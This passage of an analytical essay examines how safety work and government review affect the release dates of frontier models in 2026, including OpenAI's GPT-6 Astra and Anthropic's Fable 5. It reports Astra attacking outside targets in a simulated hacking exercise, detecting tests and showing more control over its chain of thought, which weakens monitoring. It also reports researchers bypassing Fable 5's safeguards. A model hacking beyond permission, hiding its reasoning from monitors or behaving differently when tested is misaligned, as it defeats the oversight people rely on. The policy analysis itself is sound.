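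OpenAI disclosed the problem on launch day in its *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary that lists the decline among the most important facts about the release. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI expected that if the decline continued at the same rate in later models, it would soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

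In Fortune, Kahn (2026) reported warnings from safety experts that Astra's unusual design might leave developers less able to monitor later agents. OpenAI was fairly confident that changes to the architecture did not explain the most worrying shift, Astra's greater control over what it wrote in its chain of thought. The company was still looking for the cause and did not know whether it could reverse the shift in future models.

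Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one high setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would otherwise. Although OpenAI had slowed the launch for safety, Apollo had only three days with Astra in total, and it concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

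AISI ran simulations in which a hard hacking exercise seemed to have been left connected to the internet by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected a simulation, so it might have behaved differently on a live network. But this is close to what had gone wrong in July, and AISI's result is much less reassuring than OpenAI's test with the planted target.

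OpenAI justified the release by saying that Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, the monitoring system flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor relied partly on the models' chain of thought. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 80 cases from the first but only 40 from the second because the second revealed less, the second would look twice as safe without being any safer.

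This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The monitor could also see Astra's actions, and Astra did better in several other tests where OpenAI graded what the model did, regardless of what it had written beforehand. Still, OpenAI was relying on tests of good behaviour to excuse a decline in its ability to check for bad behaviour, and that decline makes some of those tests less trustworthy. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in a test does not establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

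### Why hacking delayed the release and monitoring did not

OpenAI's leaders understood both problems, so a lack of understanding cannot explain why the company waited for one and not the other. The decline in monitoring was legible in Dai's sense, since the chief scientist discussed it with journalists on launch day.

One difference is that OpenAI had a rule for hacking. Once it could not rule out the Critical level, its framework required safeguards during development and before release, and someone had to approve them. OpenAI had published no comparable threshold for how well it must be able to monitor a model. Employees who wanted to delay the launch over hacking could cite that rule, while those worried about monitoring would have had to persuade the company to make an exception.

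OpenAI has since come closer to setting one. In the system card, it promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is. If it sets one and keeps to it, the monitoring problem could hold back a later model.

The Hugging Face incident also made a difference, because the hacking had a real victim and the breach had embarrassed OpenAI six weeks before the launch. The incident involved a model acting without permission rather than criminals misusing one, so misalignment can cause delay as well as misuse. OpenAI paused training over misaligned behaviour after it had seen such behaviour do harm. The loss of monitoring had not harmed anyone, and it becomes dangerous only if a model misbehaves unnoticed.

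A third difference, which may matter more than the other two, is how long the problems would take to fix. OpenAI could improve refusals, classifiers and network security within weeks, but it did not know what had caused the decline in monitoring, and fixing that might have required new research or a new model.

The simple rule for release dates misses this because, under that rule, a developer waits as long as it is willing to and then releases the model with the work unfinished. A developer that looks ahead would not start waiting for something it cannot finish in time. Suppose it will wait at most 60 days, the hacking safeguards will take 27 days, and restoring the ability to monitor the model will take 180. Monitoring would still not be restored after 60 days, so the developer releases on day 27. If a research breakthrough cut the 180 days to 50, waiting would become worthwhile, and the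 developer would release on day 50 instead.

In this example, progress on a hard problem delays the release by 23 days, the opposite of what Dai predicts. Further progress, from 50 days to 40, would make the release earlier again. The example exaggerates by treating the problem as either solved or unsolved, when a partial improvement in monitoring would have helped somewhat. But it suggests why companies might wait for manageable problems to be solved and launch despite harder ones, even when their leaders consider the harder ones more serious.

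The difficulty of reversing some harms should have pushed OpenAI the other way. The 2025 critique of the framework considered misuse for hacking relatively low-stakes when a model is offered as an online service, because people would probably notice small abuses first and the company could then withdraw the model. Withdrawal is a weaker safeguard for Astra, which could help someone build an attack that keeps working after OpenAI has closed the account. It is weaker still against misconduct that monitoring misses, because OpenAI wouldn't know it had a reason to withdraw the model.

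### Rivals, share offerings and departing staff

OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic, its main competitor, said in its 14 August risk report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

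On 1 September, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The same day, Anthropic launched new versions of Fable and Mythos whose safeguards intervened less often, after customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too much. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic promised 85% fewer interruptions on medical and biological questions, and about 60% fewer per session on hacking for some users. Interruptions can fall because classifiers become more accurate or because the standard is loosened, and it isn't possible to tell which from the percentages alone.

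OpenAI also lacked a comfortable lead. It told reporters that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). But the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1 (Willison, 2026). Astra also trailed a new model from Meta. OpenAI gave up some time for safety, even though a developer in that position has none to give up in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

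OpenAI does not appear to have used the exception it added to its framework in 2025 for cases where rivals act recklessly. Using it would have required a public announcement, and the company made none. It said Astra met the ordinary requirements.

Competition might still have decided when the slowdown ended. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic's launch, in a week when Google and Meta also announced updates. But OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, before any of these announcements, and it declared the safeguards sufficient on the day of Anthropic's launch. The dates would be the same if OpenAI had simply finished its safety work, and no insider has disputed that explanation.

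Both companies were also preparing to go public. Axios expected Anthropic to publish its prospectus as soon as the following week, while OpenAI was at an earlier stage. As with Fable 5 in June, a coming share sale was a reason to hurry but also to be careful, because another incident like the one at Hugging Face could have put investors off.

Keeping staff may have been a more immediate concern. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI, as had Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist, Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Axios did not give their reasons. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for employees made OpenAI willing to accept a longer delay. The argument that competition makes safety progress irrelevant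 to deployment timing tends to consider only competition for customers, which usually shortens delays.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered the slowdown a positive sign and a possible guide for future cases. In her view, pacing development means that companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether voluntarily or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. By that test, whether a delay of four weeks or a year is long enough depends on whether the safeguards work.

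Her test depends on who sets the standard. OpenAI decided for itself what counted as sufficient protection for Astra, and it kept the full report behind that decision private. It also said on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). But the definition of Critical was the same on 1 September as on 7 August, so OpenAI did not clear Astra by changing that definition.

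Others doubted that a short pause could fix the problem. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the labs were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread" than they first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Freedman believed OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but he expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its own models are aligned. Astra made that verification harder. A developer that can see less of what its model is doing will find fewer reasons to delay release, even if the model is no safer.

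## Government holds on release, and the race with China

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves how long to hold back Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. In June 2026, the US government also began to influence when the strongest American models went on sale. Yet senior officials argued against slowing down, because China would overtake the United States. This geopolitical objection is harder to answer than the commercial one, since it would still apply if every American developer agreed to wait.

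### Why a race between countries might rule out a pause

"We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, five days after Astra's launch. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the four assumptions behind this view, then argues against the view.

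1. Someone can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.
2. A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not could dominate them all.
3. A country's security and prosperity therefore depend on who gets that power.
4. A rival is already racing, or probably will.

People who accept all four think the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. The top two rows of the table give Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs for one country. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither raced (3 each) than if both did (2 each).

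| One country's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with a shared danger added | 2.5 | −1 |
| Hold back, with a shared danger added | 3 | −1.5 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing also raises the risk of catastrophes that would hit the winner, such as loss of control of AI or a war to stop a rival from getting it. The bottom two rows show how this could change the choice, using an illustrative penalty of 1.5 points to both countries for each country that races. Racing is still better against a rival that races, but it is now worse against a rival that holds back. With these numbers, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race.

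Bessent's argument therefore depends heavily on his certainty about China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and point out that a country can influence its opponent's choices. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But they note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Even if both governments wanted to pause, each would struggle to verify that the other had, which gives Bessent's side a reason not to rely on China's intentions.

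### How far ahead the United States is

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, and names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese companies developing frontier models. The best Chinese models were probably some months behind in late 2026, though the gap varied widely between kinds of work.

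In one direct comparison by Anthropic in June, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in a disputed test, and wrote the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable 5, could write that demonstration too. The result shows that a Chinese company didn't need American help with routine hacking tasks, but it is little evidence of how large the gap between Chinese and American models is on hard ones.

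The size of a country's lead determines how long it can wait before its rival catches up. If the United States is six months ahead and China never waits, American developers could wait 60 days three times, or 90 days twice, before China caught up. Each wait would use up less of the lead if Chinese developers rely on copying American models, because they would have nothing new to copy during the wait. If copying accounts for half of their progress, each wait would use up half as much.

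President Trump has insisted that "[w]e are leading China, and all others", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. That weakens the claim that the country cannot pause, since a leader has more room to wait than anyone else. The best reply is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, so a short pause may let China catch up more than it once would have. If China's research ran at twice its earlier speed, a 60-day American pause would give it time to make what used to be four months' worth of progress.

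### The June order on early access

By spring 2026, some people in the administration wanted the government to check new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". But in May, Trump withdrew a draft order hours before a signing ceremony because of concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

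The draft had reportedly allowed 90 days for the government's review, but Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allowed up to 30. Fear of China seems to have shortened the delay the government would consider, but not eliminated it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders a framework for voluntary early access |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
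| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 4 August | AI companies and officials meet at the White House to settle the framework |

Under the order, a group led by the National Security Agency would develop a framework for developers to share models before release. The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence. A 30-day review may delay a launch by less than 30 days, because government testers can work alongside the developer's own. If the developer still has 20 days of testing left when it hands over the model, a full 30-day review delays the launch by ten days.

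### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after the administration signed the order for voluntary access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reportedly gave the company as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. A White House official later described the controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

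The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because many weaker models could find the same flaws. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the end of the controls to these commitments, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in his letter lifting the controls.

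The new classifier was probably a condition for Fable 5's return, which would support the view that safety progress affects release dates. But it cannot have been the only condition, because Mythos 5, which lacked the hacking safeguards, had already gone back to selected organisations on 26 June. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", so the improvement may have mattered more as a response to the government's complaint than as protection against hackers.

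Anthropic has not said whether the classifier or the talks took longer. If engineers finished the classifier on 20 June and the talks lasted until 30 June, finishing it a week earlier would not have changed when Fable 5 returned. If the talks finished first, each day saved on the classifier would have brought Fable 5 back a day sooner.

Wei Dai's argument turns on whether a problem looks unsolved to the people deciding, and here the officials and the developer disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks with four measures:

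- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, they might not have stopped Fable 5. Research on measuring risk can therefore keep a model on the market without making it safer.

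The government may also have had motives other than safety. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two sides were in court. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether it was a safety measure or an attempt to damage a company the government disliked. If the hold came from a political dispute, it would be a poor test of whether solving safety problems speeds up release.

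Stratfor, a geopolitical risk firm, warned that Washington's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing models. A foreign customer who loses a model overnight has good reason to look for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off. The effect on development was probably smaller than the effect on sales, because the restrictions cost the companies revenue but did not stop either one from training its next model.

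The order against Anthropic also shows that rivalry between countries can delay a release. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, and a government that fears a rival may want to keep its best models at home. It would then have a reason to hold a model back from the public while encouraging the developer to keep building.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. They cited security concerns, and the government was still building its framework for testing models. This was the first time the federal government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

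OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government supported OpenAI's plans for a wider launch unless further testing raised concerns.

Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. Planned release dates like this are rarely available. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, so the request apparently delayed the broad release by 13 days.

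The government approved the release after CAISI ran more tests and officials met with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If those tests found nothing that OpenAI had to fix, better safeguards would not have ended the wait sooner, though faster or more conclusive tests might have. The case is evidence that safety concerns can delay a release, but only weak evidence that progress on safeguards brings one forward.

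OpenAI said at the time that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to get a broad release soon. The government had imposed its export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused.

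### Licensing without published rules

Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system. The government was deciding who could use the strongest models early and when the public could have them, even though Trump's order had ruled out mandatory licensing. Conner opposes the administration and stresses how a president could abuse such power, for instance by holding back a critic's model and approving a friendly company's. His description of the system still fits how GPT-5.6 reached the public.

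The White House meeting in August produced a new voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept it private, which annoyed smaller developers. More than two months later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether a developer could still share its models with other governments.

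This secrecy affects whether safety research can change a release date. Suppose the government published a rule requiring models to block 99% of a set of test attacks. A developer whose safeguards blocked 95% would know what to improve, and research that closed the gap a week sooner could bring the release forward by a week. If the government doesn't publish a standard, the developer cannot tell whether better safeguards, a concession or a friendlier relationship with the White House will end the wait.

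De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, similarly distinguishes a governance process with published thresholds and time limits from official discretion. She accepts that some review before release is reasonable and suggests that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review while keeping its tests secret. Dai's argument would then apply more directly, because developers would know which problems they had to solve before release.

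Government review could also reduce the commercial pressure to rush if every American developer faced the same wait, since none would lose ground to another. But the June measures restricted one developer at a time. Anthropic could not offer its best models for 19 days while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, and then OpenAI alone had to limit GPT-5.6.

### Proposals to make waiting affordable

The companies themselves have asked for help slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark calling for a coordinated slowdown or pause across countries. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation with the power to slow frontier development. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that both companies filed to go public in the same fortnight and kept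 promoting their products. Their behaviour fits a sincere wish for rules that bind everyone, but a company also gives up nothing by calling for coordination if nobody acts on the call.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would address Bessent's objection, since a country could wait more safely if it could check whether its rival was waiting too. By early December the United States and China had not agreed to limit the speed of AI development.

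Dario Amodei made a more specific proposal in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, compared with 24 hours for Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview.

A fixed wait would avoid the effect that worries Dai. If a developer must wait 75 days and solves every legible problem in 20, it must still wait the other 55, which gives researchers time to look for illegible ones. But the developer would gain nothing by finishing its safeguards early, so it would have less reason to hurry than Anthropic had under its old pledge to pause. A power to block training until a model is safe enough would instead reward faster safety work and shorten the wait whenever that work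 succeeded.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some basis, because a large company can more easily pay for audits and lawyers than a new competitor can, and smaller developers have already complained about a framework that Washington agreed with the biggest ones. The 60 to 90 day wait would help Anthropic less obviously, because it would mostly bind companies that already have a much stronger model, and their rivals could use the time to catch up.

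Others suspect the companies do not want binding rules at all. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of supporting regulation in public while paying lobbyists to fight it. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The closest thing to a common agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. No foreign government signed it. Its title reflects Trump's decision that day to have federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

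The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of oversight:

- controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign. The text leaves open the possibility that the commitments could later become law. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump also described AI at the event as a contest that would probably have no second place.

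Gan tested the accord in the race model described earlier and found that it would not slow development, because it sets no limit on speed and each lab still gains as much by going faster. If every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%. A common limit on how much the labs spend on making AI more capable would reduce the risk far more, even if the safety share stayed at 5%.

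The accord could still delay an individual release in a way that Gan's model leaves out. An outside auditor might find a fault that the developer had missed and report it to the board. Once the board members understood the problem, they might wait until the company fixed it. In Dai's terms, the audit would have made an illegible problem legible. Whether this happens depends on how much access the auditor gets and whether the board is willing to stop a valuable launch.

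### Safety research in a country that will not wait

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would undermine technical safety research. A study showing that a model is dangerous reduces the risk only if someone can then stop or slow its deployment. If researchers find that a new model hides its intentions and that correcting this will take a year, a government that has ruled out any pause will not delay the model's release while they fix it.

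This applies less to research that produces a quick fix. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 took at most a couple of weeks, and a government in a hurry would have wanted it as much as a patient one. A race therefore favours safety work that a developer can add to a finished model. Work on slow or poorly understood problems becomes less likely to be useful, and Dai thinks time matters most for those problems.

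Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers may learn most by studying the strongest models and using them as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows alignment research, and a country loses less safety by racing than it seems to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include this reply among the arguments for racing.

That argument is stronger against a pause in training than against a delay in use. A developer's safety researchers can study a trained model whether or not customers have it. Under Amodei's proposal, they would have 60 to 90 days to study each much stronger model before it helped build a successor.

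## What the answer means for the value of safety research

Someone deciding whether to work on a legible problem needs to know how much safer a solution would make the released system, and how much it would shorten the time left for illegible problems by bringing the release forward. The second effect exists only if release dates respond to safety work.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Suppose a project lowers the risk of catastrophe by b and saves m months of safeguard development. Let p be the chance that the release is waiting on that work, and h the risk that each lost month adds by leaving less time for illegible problems. Then

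net gain = b − p × m × h

As an invented example, let b be 0.5 percentage points, m three months and h 0.4 points a month. If p, the chance that the release is waiting, is 20%, the project lowers risk by 0.26 points overall. If p is 50%, the project raises risk by 0.1 points. It breaks even when p is b / (m × h), or about 42%.

The developer's tolerated delay limits the loss, because it caps the time a project can cost, however many months of work the project saves.

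| Longest wait the developer will accept | Most time the project can cost | Net gain if p is 50% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | +0.3 points | None |
| 2 months | 2 months | +0.1 points | 63% |
| 3 months or more | 3 months | −0.1 points | 42% |

In the top row, the project is worth doing even if the release is certain to be waiting on it. Some planners expect companies to be more patient than they are in that row. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for aligning advanced AI, includes a scenario in which the leading company would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The bottom row applies to a leader like that.

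The formula makes legible work look somewhat better than it is, because it uses the same b whether or not the release is waiting. If a developer would never release with the problem open, someone would have solved it before release anyway, so the project changes only the release date. Suppose b is 0.5 points when the developer would have released regardless, and zero when it would have waited for a full solution. The net gain is then (1 − p) × 0.5 − p × 1.2, and the break-even p falls from 42% to 29%. A developer that would wait only so long falls in between. If it would have waited a month and then released with the problem open, the project removes that month of delay but also makes the system safer.

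A safety gain can also disappear when developers aim for a fixed level of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques "may not always reduce existential risk". For example, a developer might release once the risk it can see falls to 10%. If that risk is now 15% and ordinary work lowers it by one point a month, the release is five months away. A new technique that removes three points at once would let the developer release after two months, still at 10%, and researchers would have three fewer months to work on the risks the developer can't see.

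### What a lost month costs

Nobody has measured h. The nearest estimate comes from Gan's race model, in which one more month of development at the speed of the three racing labs would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. That drop of about 2 points is five times the 0.4 points assumed above, but it covers every kind of danger, and safety knowledge in the model protects against all of them. Dai expects researchers and funders to neglect illegible problems too, which would leave few people working on them during the extra month.

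An extra month can even do harm. In Gan's model, if all the danger comes from having models in use and is the same at every level of capability, slower development only lengthens the exposure. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that humanity faces a background risk of extinction from other causes while it waits. A full estimate of h would subtract both of these harms.

Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the benefit of waiting depends on how productive safety research is. In the paper's scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months to halve the hazard. Bringing the final model under a fixed ceiling on monthly risk would take at least 17.2 months of such work. The lab has 30 months: 18 for development at full speed and 12 before a rival could catch up. If research were half as productive, the same protection would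 take more than 34 months, so no schedule could deliver it in time. Productivity is probably even harder to guess for problems whose solutions nobody can yet describe.

How much a lost month matters also depends on when it is lost. *Slowing AI* argues that, roughly, time just before AI becomes dangerous is more valuable than earlier time. In Gan's race model, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month sprint. Losing a month between two chatbot releases probably matters much less, unless it also brings every later model forward.

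Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to think that h is usually positive. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers have made less progress by the time the next level arrives. But this argument concerns the speed of development, and researchers lose little if a finished model goes on sale a month early and its successor arrives when it would have anyway.

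Some of Dai's readers doubted that illegible problems matter enough for h to be large. One commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* argued that the longer a problem goes without anyone describing a clear route from it to catastrophe, the more likely it is that no such route exists. A commenter on Dai's original post thought that most of the philosophical problems could wait for help from an advanced AI if the AI accepts correction, but conceded that somebody would then have to decide when and how to correct it. That is close to one of Dai's own worries. If most illegible problems can wait until after release, h is small even when safety work moves release dates a lot.

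### Four replies to Dai's advice

**Much useful safety work never delays a release.** The commenter who defended Carlsmith's move to Anthropic argued this about the model spec. They expected a worse spec to raise the risk of an AI takeover, and to make the future worse even without one, but not to slow anyone down. For work on the spec, then, p in the formula is close to zero even though b is not.

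The evidence mostly supports this. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between principles, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the model spec. Anthropic and OpenAI have released many models since, and neither is known to have delayed one over its spec. But p may not stay at zero. After a 2025 update made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat personality faults as reasons to block a launch, and a clearer spec could help it fix them sooner. A better-behaved model is also a better product, so this work could speed up a release even when no safety team is holding it back, as training on human feedback probably did for ChatGPT.

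Safety work can also leave the arrival dates of new capabilities unchanged if it uses computing power that would otherwise have served customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the computing power from capability research. In the paper's scenario, giving up 11.5% of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Taking the computing power from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives researchers more time for illegible problems. Neither result holds if the safety research also makes models more capable.

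**Problems are easiest to study once they are legible.** The commenter who defended Carlsmith also argued that the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then demonstrate a fault in a real model, try a fix and see whether it works. Dai compared problems that are equally easy to solve, but in practice legible ones tend to be easier.

This is a good reason to expect a larger b, but work on an easier problem also tends to save more months. If both b and m double, the net gain or loss doubles and the break-even p stays at 42%. The reply therefore helps only if the gain in safety grows faster than the time saved, or if the developer's limited patience caps the time lost. The commenter also admitted that legible problems attract more researchers. One more person on a crowded problem adds less safety and saves less time, so both the benefit and the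 harm shrink.

**Legible work may be a prerequisite for work on illegible problems.** Dai credits this argument to Christiano, who defended his early work on human feedback partly on these grounds. In the example with a 50% chance that the release is waiting, the project does 0.1 points of net harm. An extra month for illegible problems is worth 0.4 points, so if researchers learn something from the project that saves them about a week on those problems, the gain offsets the harm.

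That standard is easy to meet for problems that build on current methods, such as supervising models more capable than their supervisors, but much of Dai's own list is harder. For example, better refusal training is unlikely to teach anyone how to stop power from corrupting the people who hold it. Dai also replied that if legible problems lead to less legible ones, researchers should ask whether even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to aim for.

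Work on legible problems can also make illegible ones worse. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* worried about this more than about lost time, and gave as the main example human feedback, which can reward faults that people miss. In that case b may be negative, and the project does harm even if the release date stays the same.

**Showing that defences fail can justify more caution.** A study that shows this makes m negative in the formula, because it adds months to the work. For example, Fable 5 was withdrawn after Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards, although politics may have played a part. The effect is less reliable when there is no quick fix. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-6 Astra despite the decline in monitoring.

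Dai also concluded that researchers should be ready to move on from an illegible problem, because work on it can quickly turn from good to harmful once someone makes it legible. The formula suggests a more gradual change. As leaders come to understand a problem, p rises, and in the first example the work stays worthwhile until p passes 42%. If the developer will never wait more than a month, the work stays worthwhile however high p rises. Another reader pointed out that working on a half-understood problem can be a good way to make it legible, which is what Dai wants.

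### Problems that developers will recognise late

A commenter thought that a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, already contained the core of Dai's argument. Shlegeris imagined a company close to building AI powerful enough to transform the world, with less careful rivals not far behind. He asked what technical research done now would improve that company's plan for keeping its AI under control. The commenter restated this in Dai's terms as looking for problems that AI companies don't yet see but will probably recognise by the time they are about to deploy such a system.

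Both men would steer researchers away from problems that companies are already solving. But Shlegeris wants solutions ready for when leaders need them, while Dai first wants to get leaders to see the problem. The commenter attributed this difference to expectations about what leaders will notice on their own. Many researchers who work on current models expect faults to become obvious as AI improves, as some faults did after ChatGPT's release and after reports of chatbots feeding users' delusions. Dai doubts that philosophical problems will become obvious in this way.

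They also depend on different assumptions about release dates. Suppose leaders recognise a problem one month before a model is ready, and solving it from scratch takes six months. A developer that will wait at most two months knows this isn't long enough, so it releases on schedule with the problem unsolved. If researchers have already prepared a solution, the developer releases a safer model on the same day. But a developer that would wait as long as necessary would have released five months late. For that developer, the prepared solution brings the release forward by five months, which adds two percentage points of risk at 0.4 points a month. Shlegeris's method therefore works best when competition is intense, and if the halt assumption holds, it could do more harm than the routine legible work that Dai criticises.

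### What making a hidden problem legible achieves

If competition keeps developers from waiting, solving legible problems does little harm, but explaining illegible ones also does less good. Dai's claim that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it holds only if leaders will wait for the solution. Suppose an illegible problem needs two years of research. Under the halt assumption, explaining it to leaders delays deployment by up to two years. If they will wait at most a month, they will deploy the system with the problem unsolved. They may not wait at all for work that can't be finished in time, as seems to have happened with Astra's monitoring.

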